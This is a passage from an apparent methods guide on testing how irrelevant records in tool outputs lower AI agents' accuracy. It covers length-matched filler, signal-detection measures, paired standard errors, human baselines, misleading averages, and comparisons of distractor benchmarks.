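With q = 0.99, this is 90% for ten distractors and 37% for a hundred. A more confusing distractor lowers q and a longer output raises N, so a test that changed both couldn't separate their effects. Ghaffari and colleagues derive an upper limit on accuracy with this general form from a simplified model of how language models weigh the parts of their context. Their test of the amount of surrounding text is too small to confirm the limit. GPT-4o found the right fact in ten out of ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight out of ten with each of 300, 500 and 1,000.

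The timing of a distractor is the hardest feature to vary fairly, because an agent that goes wrong early may never reach the later steps, or may reach them with different information. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving a distractor-free run at a chosen step, then continuing it several times with the distractor and several times without it.

Testing every combination of four kinds of irrelevant content, three amounts, three positions and three timings takes 108 conditions. Changing one feature at a time from a standard condition takes only ten, but it misses combinations that do more harm than their separate effects suggest. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) found such cases in *ToolRobustBench* when they combined faults from different stages of a tool call, so it is worth adding a few combinations that seem especially likely to cause trouble.

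### Step 4: Add neutral filler of the same length

Distractors make a tool output longer, and length alone can lower performance. A third condition, with neutral filler as long as the distractors, separates the two effects:

effect of length = clean success − success with filler

effect of content = success with filler − success with distractors.

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues used this method in *Back to the Question* (November 2026) with models that take images. They asked three small open models 9,052 multiple-choice questions, each about one image, and added up to five irrelevant images as distractors. As filler, they used black images of the same size. Five distractors lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, and five black images by 3.2. The content of the distractors therefore accounted for 10.1 points, or about three quarters of the drop. On a set of counting questions, the added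 length accounted for a larger share.

Text has no exact equivalent of a black image, because random letters are conspicuous and ordinary prose has its own meaning. For an agent, the best choice is probably routine entries in the tool's usual format, such as a long list of database backup times. The closest match in research on lessons is the dull details that Tislar and Steelman used.

Trying two kinds of filler would be sensible, because if they give clearly different results, at least one isn't neutral. Researchers should also measure length in the tested model's own tokens, because models split the same text differently.

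### Step 5: Include tasks that need the odd record

An agent could pass every test described so far by discarding any record that looks out of place. To catch this, researchers can keep the records and change the request, for instance so that Nora asks what she paid for delivery. The same record is then needed in one task and irrelevant in another, so the agent has to use the request to decide whether the record is relevant.

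In *When Tools Get in the Way*, for example, telling models that tools are optional raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 points on questions that didn't need the tool. If the test had included only those questions, the instruction would have looked like a pure improvement.

Lin and colleagues took a similar precaution in one experiment. They made three versions of each of 33 tasks. The correct decision was to allow an action in one version, block it in another and wait for missing evidence in the third, so an agent that allowed everything would score 33.3%.

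*Signal detection theory*, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, gives a way to combine the two kinds of task. Let H be the share of needed records that the agent uses, and F the share of irrelevant records that it uses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The agent's ability to tell the records apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and its caution is

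c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

In this invented example, researchers warn an agent that some records may be irrelevant. A higher c means that the agent is less likely to use any record, relevant or not.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Needed records used (H) | 95% | 85% |
| Irrelevant records used (F) | 20% | 8% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 1.64 + 0.84 = 2.49 | 1.04 + 1.41 = 2.44 |
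| Caution (c) | −0.40 | 0.18 |

(The sums use unrounded values.)

The warning cut the share of irrelevant records the agent used by more than half, but it also raised the share of needed records the agent missed from 5% to 15%. The agent became more cautious but no better at telling the records apart. A test that measured only the use of irrelevant records would not show this, and the warning would look like a success. More caution may still be worthwhile if acting on a wrong record does much more harm than missing a needed one.

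The calculation assumes that the agent's internal relevance scores for needed and irrelevant records follow normal curves with the same spread, which may not be true. It also gives no finite value when a share is exactly 0% or 100%. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of used records and 1 to each total before calculating the shares.

### Step 6: Repeat the runs and compare them in pairs

Since every task appears in both conditions, researchers can compare each task with itself. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks once in each condition, with these invented results:

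| | Succeeds with distractors | Fails with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds clean | 130 | 30 |
| Fails clean | 10 | 30 |

The agent succeeds on 160 clean tasks and 140 with distractors, so the drop is 10 points. Only the 40 tasks with different results in the two conditions affect that figure. If b tasks succeed only in the clean condition, c succeed only with distractors and n is the total, then

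drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √{[(b + c) / n − drop²] / n}.

Here the standard error is √[(0.20 − 0.01) / 200], or 3.1 points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 6.0 points. An analysis that ignored the pairing would use

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200),

or 4.3 points, for a margin of 8.4. It would need about 390 tasks in each condition to match the precision of the paired analysis.

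Agents often get different results when they repeat a task, so some of the 40 changes are probably due to chance. The ten tasks that succeeded only with distractors therefore don't show that distractors helped. Running the clean condition twice shows how many changes to expect when the input stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

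An average can also hide large changes in which tasks succeed. In SafeActBench, the model Qwen3.8-Flash had similar success rates with two harnesses, 62.1% and 59.3%. Lin and colleagues also counted a case as solved if at least two of its three runs succeeded. By that measure, 75 cases were solved only with one harness and 59 only with the other.

Running each task several times gives a better estimate, but five runs of 200 tasks are not 1,000 independent results. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites evidence that correct standard errors for repeated runs can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. A simple solution is to average each task's runs in each condition, find the difference between the two averages, and calculate the margin of error from the 200 differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends both collecting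 several answers to each question and analyzing the differences between matched questions.

Averaging over repeated answers can make a comparison much more precise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), it reduces the standard error of a paired comparison of two models on 164 programming problems from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

Researchers should decide beforehand how large a drop they would tolerate, and call an agent robust only if the whole margin of error stays below that limit. A small, non-significant drop doesn't prove robustness. If the limit were 3 percentage points and a fifth of the tasks changed result between a single run with the irrelevant content and a single run without it, even an agent with no observed drop would need about 850 tasks to pass.

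### Step 7: Test people where possible

A human baseline shows whether the tasks are reasonable and whether people lose as much accuracy as the agent. Participants should know the shop's rules and have the same tools as the agent, including any search function. They can easily read Nora's three orders, but 12,000 tokens of other people's chats would take over half an hour to read. A baseline is therefore practical only for shorter outputs.

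People also remember tasks, whereas an agent can start afresh each time. Each person should therefore see a task in only one condition, with half the group getting the clean version and the other half getting the one with distractors. Another option is to give each person matched tasks on different days, as Hickendorff did with Dutch pupils. Both methods need more tasks or participants than a test of an agent, because nobody solves exactly the same task in both conditions.

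### What to measure

The success rate misses much of what distractors do to an agent. These five measures cover the main effects.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Clean success minus success with distractors | 80% − 70% = 10 points |
| Success under every distractor | Share of tasks that succeed with every distractor tried | The refund is right whether the extra order is for a bookcase, a rug or another lamp |
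| Distractor uptake | Share of runs in which a distractor appears in the answer or action | The agent adds the delivery charge |
| Extra work | Calls and tokens with distractors minus those in the clean condition | The agent looks up the bookcase's delivery record |
| Wrong actions | Share of runs with each kind of incorrect action | The agent refunds the wrong order, or pays before checking the policy |

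Shi and colleagues used a measure for GSM-IC that counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it, each with a different distractor. This gets harder with each version added, so researchers should compare agents only on the same number of versions per problem.

Uptake is easier to detect when the distractor has an unusual value. If the delivery charge is $6.37, a refund of $24.37 almost certainly includes it. Ghaffari and colleagues checked every wrong answer in their test of amount this way and found that each was a value from a decoy sentence. Repeating the task with a different charge gives even stronger evidence, because the refund will usually change too if the agent is using the charge.

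Counts of extra work should leave out the tokens in the distractors themselves, which would otherwise make every agent look less efficient. Call and token counts can also rank distractors differently from success rates. *ToolMenuBench* (2026), which tests methods for choosing the tools an agent can see, reports all three measures for six types of distracting tool. With one of these methods, the "premature" type had the lowest success rate (84.4%) but also the fewest calls to wrong tools and the fewest tokens.

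Tests should count each kind of failure separately, because a drop in one kind can be offset by a rise in another. In SafeActBench's single-action cases, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of runs with one harness and 29% with another. But it wrongly took no action in 1% of runs with the first harness and 37% with the second, so its overall failure rate was nearly the same.

### Does the agent know what is relevant?

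None of these measures shows whether an agent failed to recognise a distractor or recognised it and still went wrong. Huynh and colleagues tested this with images, using a method close to the crossing-out test suggested earlier for pupils. The model first chose the image the question was about, then answered with all the images still present. In another condition, the researchers told it which image to use.

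On questions about the sizes of objects, the model Qwen2.5-VL picked the right image 99.4% of the time with five distractors. Yet the share of questions it answered correctly in every order of the answer options fell from 70.7% without distractors to 36.4% with them.

Across all five sets of questions, distractors lowered this model's average accuracy by 13.1 points, and telling it which image to use recovered only 2.3 of them. Even when it chose the right image by itself, it recovered only a quarter of the loss. Removing the other images after a correct choice restored its accuracy completely. Its problem was therefore closer to failing to ignore irrelevant images than to failing to identify the relevant one. Another model, LLaVA-OneVision, picked the right image only 26% to 34% of the time with five distractors, so poor identification was a much bigger part of its problem.

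These were small models, and choosing an image may be easier than choosing a record. But the same conditions would work for an agent. It could list the orders that matter for Nora's refund, then make the refund with all the orders present or with only those on its list. If it listed the right order and still refunded $24 when the others were present, better judgement of relevance wouldn't be enough to prevent the mistake.

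### How averages can exaggerate the damage

The way researchers combine scores can change a result as much as the distractors do. The largest fall in NoisyBench was 80.6%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues calculated it from the harmonic mean of 11 scores:

harmonic mean = 11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁).

A score close to zero makes its term in the denominator very large. With hard negatives, this model scored 0.8% in the simulated shop, which contributes 1.25 to a denominator of 1.74, while the other ten scores together contribute 0.49. If the shop score had been 1.8%, the overall fall would have been 68%.

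The arithmetic mean, by contrast, fell by about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. The table compares the two averages for the same model.

| Distractor | Fall in harmonic mean | Fall in arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Random chats | 29.2% | 23.3% |
| Hard negative | 80.6% | 44.7% |

Random documents lowered the harmonic mean more than twice as much as random chats did, but the two lowered the arithmetic mean by about the same amount. For the other six models, hard negatives lowered the harmonic mean by 30% to 44% and the arithmetic mean by 21% to 36%. The harm was substantial by either measure, but neither average means very much when the tests range from mathematics to social bias. Reporting the drop on each test separately would be clearer.

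For most of its tests, NoisyBench also uses *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This can hide the damage irrelevant content does. A model that gets half its attempts right has a 99.6% chance of at least one success in eight, so a fall from 90% to 50% on single attempts would hardly change pass@8. NoisyBench sensibly uses the chance that all k attempts succeed for its shop and airline tasks, since an agent that pays refunds has to be right the first time.

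### How existing benchmarks compare

The table compares five benchmarks, and the image tests by Huynh and colleagues, with this protocol.

| Test | Researchers | What it does well | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC | Shi and colleagues | Checks distractors by hand and varies topic, names and numbers separately | No tools |
| NoisyBench | Lee and colleagues | Runs the same tasks clean and with three kinds of distractor | Distractors are in the prompt and differ in length |
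| AgentNoiseBench | Wang and colleagues | Changes tool outputs, runs each task four times, and counts steps and tokens | Main scores mix irrelevant text with errors and failures |
| ToolRobustBench | Zheng and colleagues | Changes tool outputs at three levels of severity and finds the first stage that failed | Tool-output scores include missing and conflicting evidence |
| SafeActBench's distractor experiment | Lin and colleagues | Counts lookups and actions separately, with and without a decisive record | Only 42 or 43 cases per comparison |
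| Image questions | Huynh and colleagues | Matches the length of distractors and separates choosing from answering | Images only, with no tools |

SafeActBench is the best starting point for a better agent test because it already tracks which evidence an agent has found and uses a program to score every action. It would mainly need more cases with distractors, filler of the same length, and requests that make the odd record relevant.

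A useful version of the test could use 200 tasks, each run three times in each of three conditions (clean, filler and distractors), for a total of 1,800 runs. Repeating the clean runs would also show how much results vary by chance. Adding 100 tasks in which the odd record is needed, also run three times each, would take another 300 runs.
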